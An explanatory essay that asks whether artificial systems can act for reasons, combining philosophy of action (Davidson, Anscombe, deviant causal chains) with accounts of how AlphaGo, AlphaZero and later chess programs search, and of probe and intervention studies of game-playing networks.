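# Can artificial systems act for reasons?

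## What is it to act for a reason?

To act for a reason is to do something in light of a consideration that, as the agent sees it, counts in favor of doing it. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, or a doctor switches a patient to another drug because the first one made the patient dizzy. Philosophers care about such action because much else seems to depend on it. Emma Borg, a philosopher at the University of London, told Mölder (2025), in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, that to be an agent is to be able to respond appropriately to reasons, and that it is hard to imagine how people could have concepts like praise and blame if they did not think of themselves this way.

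Whether an artificial system can act for reasons is a newer question, and programs that play chess and Go are a convenient test case. Such a program selects a few legal moves, examines what might follow from each, and plays one. Spectators readily say that it played the move because the move won a piece. That may be just a manner of speaking, as when people say that a car refuses to start. To find out whether it is more than that, we need to know what a person does when she acts for a reason.

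Suppose a chess player moves her knight to a square where it attacks her opponent's king and rook at once, which is called a fork. Her opponent must deal with the threat to the king, so if nothing can capture the knight first, she can take the rook on her next turn. If someone asks her why she moved the knight there, she will answer that it forks the king and rook.

### Three kinds of reason

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anybody notices it. If a knight move wins a rook, that is a normative reason to play it, even before the player spots it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration in light of which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour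 of it, and an honest minister may bring it in for that reason. A corrupt one may bring in the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The normative reason still exists in the second case, but it isn't her motivating reason.

An *explanatory reason* is any fact that explains why something happened, whether or not anyone acted on it. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of missing a lecture because he overslept. The oversleeping explains his absence, but it is not a reason for which he missed the lecture, since he did not consider it and stay away because of it. The same fact can be a motivating reason for something else. If a man keeps oversleeping and goes to his doctor about it, the oversleeping is the reason he acts on.

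Everything a robot does has explanatory reasons. Sandis points out that a robot's programming and surroundings will together account for its behaviour. He asks whether a robot can also act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does. Finding more explanatory reasons would not answer this question, because avalanches have explanatory reasons too.

People can also act on considerations that turn out to be false. Suppose the player has overlooked a bishop that can capture her knight. The move wins nothing, so the normative reason she thought she had does not exist. She still played it in light of the supposed win of a rook, and the fact that she believed in that win explains her move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction using Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place. Some philosophers would call the supposed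 win only an "apparent" reason, but the label matters less here than the fact that a mistaken player's move is still quite unlike oversleeping.

### States that are about something

To act in the light of the fork, the player has to represent it in some way. She believes that the knight will attack both pieces, and she wants to win the rook. Beliefs and desires are *intentional states*, meaning states that are about something. ("Intentional" does not mean "on purpose" here, although an intention is one kind of intentional state.) The *content* of such a state is how it presents the thing it is about, and this content determines what would make the state correct, satisfied or mistaken. Her belief is correct if the knight does attack both pieces, and her desire is satisfied if she wins the rook.

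Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists might be identical. But if butter is on both lists and the basket holds margarine, the shopper should correct what is in the basket, while the detective should correct his list. A belief is like the detective's list because it is meant to fit the world, whereas a desire or an intention is like the shopper's because its point is to make the world fit it.

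A state that marks a chess move as worth considering is hard to classify because it looks like both an estimate, which closer examination may prove wrong, and an instruction to examine that move first.

### Davidson: reasons as causes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that a belief and a desire explain an action by causing it. His paper of 1963 on the subject set the terms for most later work, and Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, reduces the view to a few conditions. An agent does something for a reason only if there is some feature F such that:

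1. she has a favourable attitude towards actions that have F;
2. she believes that what she is doing has F;
3. this attitude and this belief cause her, in the right way, to do it.

For the chess player, F is winning a rook. Davidson called the pair of attitude and belief her "primary reason".

The third condition is the controversial one, and Davidson had a good argument for it. Suppose the knight move also opens a line for the player's bishop, and she knows this and likes it. She now has two belief-desire pairs, and either would make the move sensible, yet she may have played it only for the fork. Something has to make it true that she moved because of the fork and not the bishop. Davidson thought causation was the obvious candidate, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to say what else "because" could mean here. If he was right, investigators can also look for evidence of whether she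 would have left the knight alone had there been no rook to win.

On his view, a primary reason is a pair of mental states, whereas a motivating reason in the sense used above is the consideration itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a minority now identify motivating reasons with mental states, partly because people who deliberate are normally thinking about the world. The chess player, for example, thinks about the rook rather than her own beliefs. But one can drop that identification and keep the causal account. The fork is then her reason, and she needs the belief and the desire in order to act on it.

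Explaining what "in the right way" means is a harder problem, which Davidson himself raised. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and he knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His belief and desire fit what happened and caused it, yet he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. The same thing can happen in chess. A player sees a fork, her hand shakes with excitement, and the knight falls from her fingers onto the square she had in mind.

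Brewer, a philosopher of mind, says the fault is that the reason-giving relation plays no causal role. The climber's belief and desire cause his slip by frightening him, and it makes no difference to the slip that they would also have been grounds for letting go. This diagnosis seems right, but it is less clear that anyone can turn it into a test.

Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* reviews attempts to rule out deviant cases. He first separates the climber from an unpractised gunman who misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs that trample the man to death. The gunman at least fired intentionally, whereas the climber did not act at all. One proposed repair requires the result to come about as the agent planned. Keil replies that plans leave out most of the detail and that events nearly always depart from them a little, usually without making us say that the agent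 acted unintentionally. Another repair leaves it to neurophysiologists to discover the normal route from belief and desire to movement. Keil objects that nothing in nature distinguishes right routes from wrong ones, just as a medicine's side effects differ from its main effects only in being unwanted. He ends up agreeing with Davidson, who kept the phrase "in the right way" but thought it hopeless to spell it out.

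Speaks records a more optimistic reply, that a belief and desire cause a simple action in the right way when they keep guiding the movement while it happens. The climber's fear does not guide his fingers. The reply may not cover every case, but it suggests what to look for in a machine. An experimenter who changes a state inside a program and gets a different move has shown that the state is a cause of the move. It takes further evidence to show that the state guides the choice, rather than only disturbing it as the climber's thought disturbed his grip.

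### Anscombe: the question "Why?"

G. E. M. Anscombe, the British philosopher who devised the shopping list example, took a different approach a few years before Davidson's paper. She defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting.

In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh describes three cases in which the question "Why?" does not apply. First, the agent may not have known what he was doing. A gardener sprays his lawn with what he thinks is weed killer, and when a neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer, he can only express surprise. Second, the movement may have been involuntary, like the jerk people sometimes make as they fall asleep. Third, the answer may mention only evidence or a cause. A man who says he knocked a cup off the table because he was startled has explained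 why it happened, but he has not given a reason for acting.

Whether an action is intentional depends on how we describe it. The gardener intentionally sprayed his lawn but did not intentionally spray it with grass killer. Similarly, a beginner at chess might move her knight to protect a pawn without noticing that the move also forks the king and rook. She moved the knight intentionally, but she did not intentionally fork anything. A spectator who thinks she moved it to make the fork is wrong about her reason, even though the fork was a good reason for the move and the move was correct. The possibility of this mistake will matter a great deal when we consider programs that play well.

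Anscombe treated "No particular reason" as a legitimate answer to the question of why someone is doing something. She compared it to answering "None" when asked how much money is in your pocket, where the question makes sense even though the amount is zero. On Singh's reading, this means that acting for a reason is narrower than acting intentionally, since one can doodle intentionally for no reason. He adds that some interpreters take Anscombe to have thought the two always go together.

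Anscombe and Davidson disagree about what a true answer to "Why?" does. For Davidson, it reports a special kind of cause. For Anscombe, it shows what made sense of the action from the agent's point of view, which is a kind of explanation that can't be reduced to a causal one. In her terms, a man who says he acted out of friendship is inviting others to see the action in a certain light, not reporting an earlier mental event that caused his body to move. Singh presents the climber as a serious problem for Anscombe's opponents because they start with a mental state and a separate movement, and then can't say how the two must be connected.

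She therefore avoids the climber problem, but Davidson's challenge about the two reasons remains unanswered. The chess player could sincerely say that she moved for the fork or that she moved for the bishop, and either answer would make sense of the move. If only one is true, we can fairly ask what makes it true, and replying "it was the light in which she saw the move" nearly repeats the question.

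A chess program's inability to answer questions may not rule out intention on Anscombe's account, because she did not confine intention to creatures that can talk. Late in the book she discusses intention in animals, and she ties the word "intentional" to a form of description that fits certain events. Her view of how people know their own actions is harder to apply to machines. She held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it, as someone writing on a blackboard can say what she is doing without looking. It is not obvious what it would mean for a program to know its own move in that way, or whether a dog's knowledge of what it is doing would meet the standard.

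### Judging and responding

Neither account makes clear how the agent must regard her reason. Must the chess player *judge* that the fork counts in favour of her move, or is it enough that the fork motivates her to make it?

Davidson himself wrote that when someone acts for a reason there is, from that person's point of view, something to be said for the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar view to T. M. Scanlon, the American moral philosopher. Supporters' favourite example is Warren Quinn's imagined man with a brute disposition to turn on radios. The man sees nothing good in having them on, and he does not want music or news. Something in him causes him to turn the knob, yet he seems not to be doing it for a reason because, on this view, he has no sense that there is something to be said for it.

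Animals and small children are a problem for the judging view. A dog that scratches at the door to be let out may well be acting for a reason, but it presumably lacks the concept of a reason and so can't judge that anything is one. People who shout at a household appliance while knowing that this will do no good are also a problem. Defenders have responded by weakening the requirement. Some say that an agent can take something as a reason without believing that it is one, as long as it seems to be one, much as a stick in water seems bent even to someone who doesn't believe it is.

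Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, by contrast, emphasize what the agent wants or cares about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone runs into a burning house to save a child, but only because he expects a reward. He has in one sense responded to the fact that the child is trapped, but he has not responded to it as the moral reason it is. Arpaly and Schroeder think he lacks the right concern, since he does not want to save the child for the child's own sake. A rival diagnosis is that he lacks a kind of knowledge, either that this fact is a reason or how to treat it as one. The example concerns credit for doing right as well as acting for a reason, and a person can act for a reason without earning that credit, as the reward-seeker certainly does. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, also counts Arpaly among the philosophers who think that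 people can exercise moral agency without being consciously aware of such things as their reasons.

Fast chess shows why this is attractive. With ten seconds left on her clock, a player moves her knight almost before she has thought about it, without consciously judging that the fork favours the move. It would be odd to say that she played it for no reason, since she would have left the knight where it was had the rook stood one square to the left. Philosophers call the capacity to recognise reasons, and to act differently when the reasons are different, *reasons-responsiveness*. Borg allows that rules of thumb can have it. A rule such as "look at the knight checks first" may qualify, unlike a habit followed without attending to any evidence, because whoever follows the rule is still attending to some of the evidence.

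Still, responding to a reason should not mean just any reliable response, since even a thermostat responds reliably to temperature. Someone who sides with Arpaly has to say what the chess player has that the thermostat lacks, and the natural answer is that the fork matters to her because she wants to win. The responding view then requires a desire, while the judging view requires a judgement, and it is an open question which would be easier to find in a machine. The strictest form of the judging view seems too strong, since it rules out the dog and the toddler along with the program. The weaker form, which requires only that a consideration seem to count in favour of something, might allow that a program can act for reasons.

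### An argument in six steps

The numbered steps below set out the argument that machines can act for reasons, and perhaps for good moral reasons. The argument is a reconstruction, and no single philosopher presents it in this form. "The program" means a program that has learned to play a game such as chess or Go.

1. The program represents some moves as worth considering.
2. To represent a move as worth considering is to be in an intentional state.
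3. Such states guide the program's choice of move as reasons guide a person's choice.
4. So the program acts for reasons.
5. Nothing bars moral considerations from playing the same part in the choices of an artificial system.
6. So an AI could act rightly for the right reasons.

Semler comes closest to the later steps. She argues that a state counts as a belief, a desire or an intention largely because of its function, that a robot without consciousness could have states with these functions, and that it could therefore act for moral reasons. But she starts from a robot that engineers might one day build, and she does not claim that existing systems even have concepts. Her argument therefore does not support steps (1) to (3), which concern existing programs.

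Step (2) depends on a theory of what gives a state its content. Step (3) brings back Davidson's unexplained phrase, because to guide a choice "as reasons guide a person's choice", a state must cause it in the right way, not merely cause it. There is also a gap between (1) and (4). The chess player's reason was that the move *forks the king and rook*, which is a feature that counts in favor of playing it. A state that only marks the move as worth a look is about the move, but does not yet include why the move deserves one. Plenty of players have had a knight move keep coming to mind before they could see what was good about it. At that stage they have something to look into, but the fork is not yet their reason for playing the move.

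Someone could accept everything down to (4) and nothing after it. In chess, the rules settle what counts as winning, and the program's builders chose winning as its goal. An agent earns the credit that philosophers call moral worth only if a moral consideration, such as a child being trapped in a burning house, matters to it in its own right. Nothing in a game of chess has to matter in that way.

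## How does a game-playing program choose which moves to consider?

A chess player looking for a move singles out only a few legal moves to examine closely, called *candidate moves*, and works out what might follow from each. Step (1) of the argument supposes that some programs do something similar, so we need to know what a program computes between receiving a position and playing a move.

The best-known example is AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves for a typical position and about 150 turns for a game, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. No computer can follow every line of play to its end in either game. A program can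 save work by stopping partway along a line and estimating who is winning, and by ignoring most of the moves at each turn.

AlphaGo uses neural networks to evaluate positions and to choose which moves to consider. These networks are mathematical functions containing many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the outputs are close to the ones the trainers want. The *value network* takes a position and estimates how good it is for the player to move. The *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a number, its *prior*, which influences how much of the search goes to that move.

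### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the human's move in each of about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an internet Go server. On positions held back from training, its top choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. AlphaGo's priors are therefore predictions of what a strong human would play.

The team then copied this network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

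AlphaGo played better with priors from the original network than with priors from the stronger one. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans pick out a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If they are right, a network can get better at choosing a move but worse at proposing moves to examine.

The stronger network did help to train the value network. The team had it play against itself, took 30 million positions, each from a different game, and trained the value network to predict who had won. An earlier attempt with complete human games had failed because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

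### How the search spends its visits

When it is AlphaGo's turn, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, with the present position at the root and a branch for each legal move. It does this through many *simulations*, each of which is one trip into the tree:

1. From the present position, the program follows the move with the highest score under the rule below. It does the same for the opponent's reply, scored from the opponent's point of view, and so on until it reaches the edge of the tree.
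2. The value network estimates the position there. The program also plays the game out to the end with a fast, crude method of picking moves, and averages the two results.
3. The program carries this result back along the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average result changes accordingly.
4. Once simulations have come the same way often enough, the program adds a new position to the tree, and the policy network supplies a prior for each legal move in it.

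The practice of examining continuations move by move before choosing is *tree search*. The rule for picking a move in the first step is to take the one with the highest value of

**Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)**

where:

- **Q** is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this move. It runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so 0.5 means winning about three times in four. A move without visits starts at 0.
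- **P** is the move's prior.
- **N** is the total number of visits to all the moves in this position.
- **n** is the number of visits to this move.
- **c** is a constant, chosen by the builders, that sets how much exploration counts against results so far. It was 5 in the AlphaGo of 2016.

Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for exploration. It is large for a move with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly while the search visits other moves. Early on, where the search goes depends largely on the priors, but with enough visits it depends mainly on the results.

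Suppose that c is 1 and that a position has three legal moves, which have received 100 visits between them. The square root of 100 is 10, so the scores are:

| Move | Prior (P) | Visits (n) | Average result (Q) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.60 × 10 / 71 ≈ 0.08 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.39 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.39 × 10 / 31 ≈ 0.13 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 × 10 / 1 = 0.10 | 0.10 |

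The next simulation will go to B. C's bonus is slightly bigger than A's, but the search doesn't choose C because C's Q is still 0 and can't rise without a visit. If A and B kept their present averages, the search would make roughly 2,800 visits before it first visited C.

Suppose one exploratory visit does go to C and returns 0.70. C's score rises to 0.70 + 0.01 × √101 / 2, or about 0.75, so the search goes back to it. If C's average stayed at 0.70, the next seventy visits would all go there.

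As the example shows, AlphaGo uses different criteria to choose which move to examine and which to play. When the search first examined C, nothing in the program had rated C as good, since its Q of 0 was only a starting value. After that visit C had the best average of the three, but if time had run out then, AlphaGo would have played A. It plays the *most visited* move because a high average from a few visits may be a fluke. This precaution guards against the kind of mistake a chess player makes when she notices a fork and moves at once, without checking whether a bishop can take her knight. If the most visited move and the move with the best average differed, the version of AlphaGo that played matches would search for longer.

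The program also has no list of candidates. Every legal move in the tree has a branch and a prior, so being a candidate is a matter of degree. We could reserve the term for moves visited at least once, or for those with a prior above some level, but we would be choosing that cutoff ourselves.

By the end of a search, the tree also contains an expected continuation, the path with the most visits. Silver and colleagues show one from an informal game against Fan Hui, then the European champion. Fan did not play the predicted reply to AlphaGo's move, but said in his commentary after the game that he preferred it.

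### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says it went against all conventional teaching. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine calculating probabilities until he saw "this move", and that AlphaGo was surely creative.

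AlphaGo played move 37 despite the low probability that a human would play it, not out of boldness. That figure does seem to come from the program, since the policy network was trained to predict human moves. But a prior that low only shrinks the move's bonus, and nothing in the rule rewards a move for being surprising.

In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey reasons that move 37 must have had a very high action value (the Q in the rule) to overcome such a low prior. That explains why the search kept returning to the move, but not why the search first tried it, since a move has no results before its first visit.

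If the program that played Lee also had c at 5, then by a rough calculation an unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.0005 × √N after N visits to the position. The bonus is 0.05 after ten thousand visits and 0.5 after a million. If the moves the program has already tried average 0.5, it might not try the unvisited move for a very long time. Early in an even game, however, the tried moves average close to 0, and a bonus of 0.05 could be enough for the program to try it. Ten thousand visits is not many for a program that could play out about a thousand games a second on each processor thread.

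Low priors can also make the search neglect a strong move. Google gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. AlphaGo's search uses priors for the opponent's replies as well as its own moves, so it would have rarely visited a reply that humans hardly ever play. That may be part of why the move worked.

### AlphaGo Zero: learning from its own search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program trained without human games. The program is given the rules of Go, but its network starts with random numbers, so it plays at random at first. One network now produces both the priors and the value estimate. The program no longer plays games out to the end with a crude method, but the selection rule is the same.

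The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. It then has two records for each position in a game: how the search divided its visits among the moves, and who eventually won. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

**(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)**

Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move a, p(a) is the network's prior and π(a) is the probability the search assigned to the move, based on how often the search visited it. The first term penalises wrong estimates of the result, and the second penalises differences between the priors and the search probabilities. A further term, omitted here, keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets for further training.

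In AlphaGo, the prior predicts a human's move, whereas in AlphaGo Zero it predicts how the program's own search will divide its visits among moves. This difference does not settle whether either prediction amounts to representing a move as worth considering.

A program that learns only from its own search could get stuck, because training gives no support to moves the search never visits. With 1,600 simulations, the search in the example above would normally finish without trying C. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root during self-play, with 75% of the weight on the network's prior and 25% on the noise. If the noise for C happened to be 0.4, its prior would rise from 0.01 to about 0.11, and the search would visit C next because of a random draw.

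After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training.

The team also measured how much of the program's strength comes from the search. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, played the move with the highest prior without looking ahead. It reached 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. That made it nearly as strong as the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144. With search, the same network reached 5,185. The priors therefore contain a lot of knowledge about Go, but the search often leads to a different move, usually a better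 one.

### Searching broadly, with a learned model, or not at all

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on a much broader search. It used *minimax*, which picks the move that leaves the program best off if the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for it. Programs of this type usually save work by *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips lines that can no longer affect the choice. Suppose the program has already found a safe move, and then finds that a knight move loses the queen to one reply. It doesn't need to look at the other replies to the knight move, because it already knows that move is worse than the safe one.

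Alpha-beta pruning drops a move only after finding something wrong with it within the depth it searches, whereas AlphaGo can neglect a move just because the move's prior is low. This lets AlphaGo concentrate on far fewer positions. Silver and colleagues report that it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, and they suggest that this approach is perhaps closer to how humans play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero for several games, and reported the same contrast in chess. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined about 70 million.

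All these programs are *model-based*, meaning that they choose by predicting the results of actions with a model of their environment. A *model-free* system chooses from learned responses without making such predictions. For these programs, the model is the rules of the game, which programmers supplied. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), is also model-based, but it learns its model. It turns the position into a list of numbers, called a "hidden state", and learns to predict how a move would change that state, along with the priors and value for the resulting state. Its search then runs through these predicted states. Training requires the predictions to be useful for planning, but doesn't require a hidden state to correspond to a legal arrangement of pieces, so the states MuZero searches may not represent future boards in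 any way that a chess player would recognise.

Ruoss and colleagues built a chess program that plays without search, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). The program is a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. *Stop Regressing* (2024), which reuses their method, describes the training data as 10 million games annotated by Stockfish 16, or 15 billion data points. The network learns to estimate how highly Stockfish would rate a move in a given position. The program gets an estimate for every legal move and plays the move with the highest one.

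This program does not distribute visits among moves, so nothing in its procedure corresponds to selecting a move for closer examination. It makes one estimate for each legal move and chooses on the basis of those estimates alone. Search still contributes to its play, because *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that Ruoss and colleagues were distilling a program that searches into a network that does not. Stockfish did the searching before training, and the network learned to approximate its results. Only experiments on the network's internal activity can determine whether it also looks ahead within a single calculation.

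The network still plays very well. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that it has 270 million adjustable numbers and a rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast chess) on Lichess, an online chess site. According to *Stop Regressing*, it also did better on chess puzzles than AlphaZero's network did without search, though AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move was substantially stronger. A different training method for the transformer then closed that gap.

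In 2026 the strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles, from a list of computer ratings dated 19 April 2026. These figures are not comparable with the Lichess rating, which comes from a different pool of players. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains that Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but a neural network now helps it evaluate positions. So the leading chess program uses learning to evaluate positions, but it does not need AlphaGo's learned priors to decide which moves to examine.

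## What do experiments show about the inside of trained game-playing networks?

Neural networks calculate in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the one before and computes a new list, until the last layers produce the priors and the value estimate. The numbers passed between layers, called the network's *activity*, are easy to record but hard to interpret, because nobody chooses what they stand for. Each layer of AlphaZero's chess network produces 16,384 unlabeled numbers, some of which may represent that a knight can fork the king and rook.

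### Probes and interventions

Researchers look for such information with a *probe*, a simple classifier that they train to read one thing from the activity. Suppose they want to know whether a network registers that the opponent's queen is open to capture. They collect thousands of positions, half of which allow the capture, and record the network's activity in each. They then train the probe to tell the two halves apart and test it on new positions. The most common kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer k a score:

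**score(k) = w(k) · x**

Here x is the list of activity values and w(k) is the list of weights the probe learns for answer k. For each answer, the probe multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to read. The ease of reading matters because a chess network receives the whole position as input, and no later layer can add facts about it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, illustrate this with a picture whose pixels are reversibly scrambled. The scrambling destroys no information, but people can no longer see what the picture shows. An accurate probe shows that the network has done some of the work of making the information readable.

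The probe itself may compute whether a queen is exposed, rather than detect information the network has already computed. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. But even a probe that outperforms these may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany an exposed queen, and the network may not use what the probe detects.

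To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need an *intervention*, which means changing the activity and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. They can push the activity towards one of the probe's answers, replace part of it with activity from another position, or set part of it to zero. Almost any damage to a network will change some of its moves, whether or not it uses the information, so a good experiment predicts how the choice will change and compares the result with that of an arbitrary change.

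Interventions can also mislead. A network may hold the same information in several places, so that changing it in one place has no effect, and a large change may push the network into a state that no real position would produce.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained probes for human chess concepts at each of the 20 layers of AlphaZero's network and at many points during its training. They used positions from 100,000 games in a chess database. Some concepts, such as king safety, came from the formulas an older version of Stockfish used to evaluate positions. The team wrote another 116, including forks and pins. AlphaZero had learned only from games against itself, so any human concepts in its network did not come from imitating people.

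Many concepts could be read from the network using probes. A probe halfway through the trained network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score of a position. Many concepts became easier to read from about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run. Others, mostly to do with pawns, stayed hard to read throughout.

The probe's worst errors included 12 positions where it rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish's formula did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. The formula can leave out an imminent capture because Stockfish's search will play it out. AlphaZero's network seems to take the capture into account, so the probe had found something close but not identical to Stockfish's concept.

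Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, with greater accuracy in later layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because they did not intervene on any of these concepts. They acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something correlated with it.

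*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Lisa Schut and colleagues, starts from the network's concepts instead of human ones. The team extracted concepts from AlphaZero's activity that seemed to be missing from human play, then had four of the world's top grandmasters study positions that illustrate them. The grandmasters got better at solving such positions, which suggests that the concepts are real regularities in chess that people can learn to use. But the study had only four players, practice may explain some of the gain, and the result does not show what role the concepts play when AlphaZero picks a move.

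### A board that nobody supplied

AlphaZero gets the board as input. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a network would work out the state of the board if it received only a list of moves. They used Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs trapped in a line between two of their own. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the training data indicated that the symbols stood for squares or that discs could change colour.

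Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games, since a new network trained without any of the games that began with one particular move, out of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Linear probes used to predict whether a square was black, white or empty had error rates above 20%. A slightly more complex probe had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

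The team then changed the network's activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and checked whether the network predicted the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each missed legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position after the intervention, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 against the altered board. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach. Othello-GPT therefore uses its record of the present board to predict moves.

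A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) revised Li and colleagues' conclusion that the network stores the board in an essentially nonlinear way. It found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they classified discs by colour. The network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc changes category every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time. A probe may therefore fail only because the experimenter has guessed the wrong categories.

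The discovery also made interventions much simpler. To make the network treat a disc as "mine", one adds the probe's direction for that answer to the activity:

**x′ = x + α · w(mine)**

Here α sets the strength of the push. This single addition worked about as well as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors per position.

Later work supports the main finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports a linear record of the board, even in a one-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, in similar ways.

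Othello-GPT is still very different from a chess player considering candidate moves. The version trained on random games does not tend to prefer good moves to bad ones, because it was trained only to predict legal moves.

### Future moves in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network looks ahead within a single pass. With search switched off, the network chooses a move in one pass through its 15 layers, and it still reaches a rating above 2,600 on Lichess.

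The team chose about 22,500 chess puzzles that have one winning line and that Leela's network solves but a weaker network does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela's network finds the knight move by looking ahead, something in its activity should represent the rook's later move to h4.

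Leela's network stores separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the team could intervene on one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a second version with a small change, such as an extra piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela's network on the original puzzle, replaced the activity on one square with activity from the altered version, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct first move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that move.

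In the tenth layer, replacing the activity on the landing square of the player's *next* move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The square that the experimenters altered and the square where the first move lands naturally matter too. Among the remaining 61 squares, the most important one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

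Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information travels. Components called *attention heads* carry information between squares, and one of them often carries it from the landing square of the later move back to the landing square of the first. A single number, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, controls this transfer. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads carry information along the paths that particular pieces can take. In puzzles with longer solutions, the team stopped these heads from carrying information out of the later landing square, so that the network could register a rook arriving on h4 but not what the rook would attack from there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles.

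A probe given the first move identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

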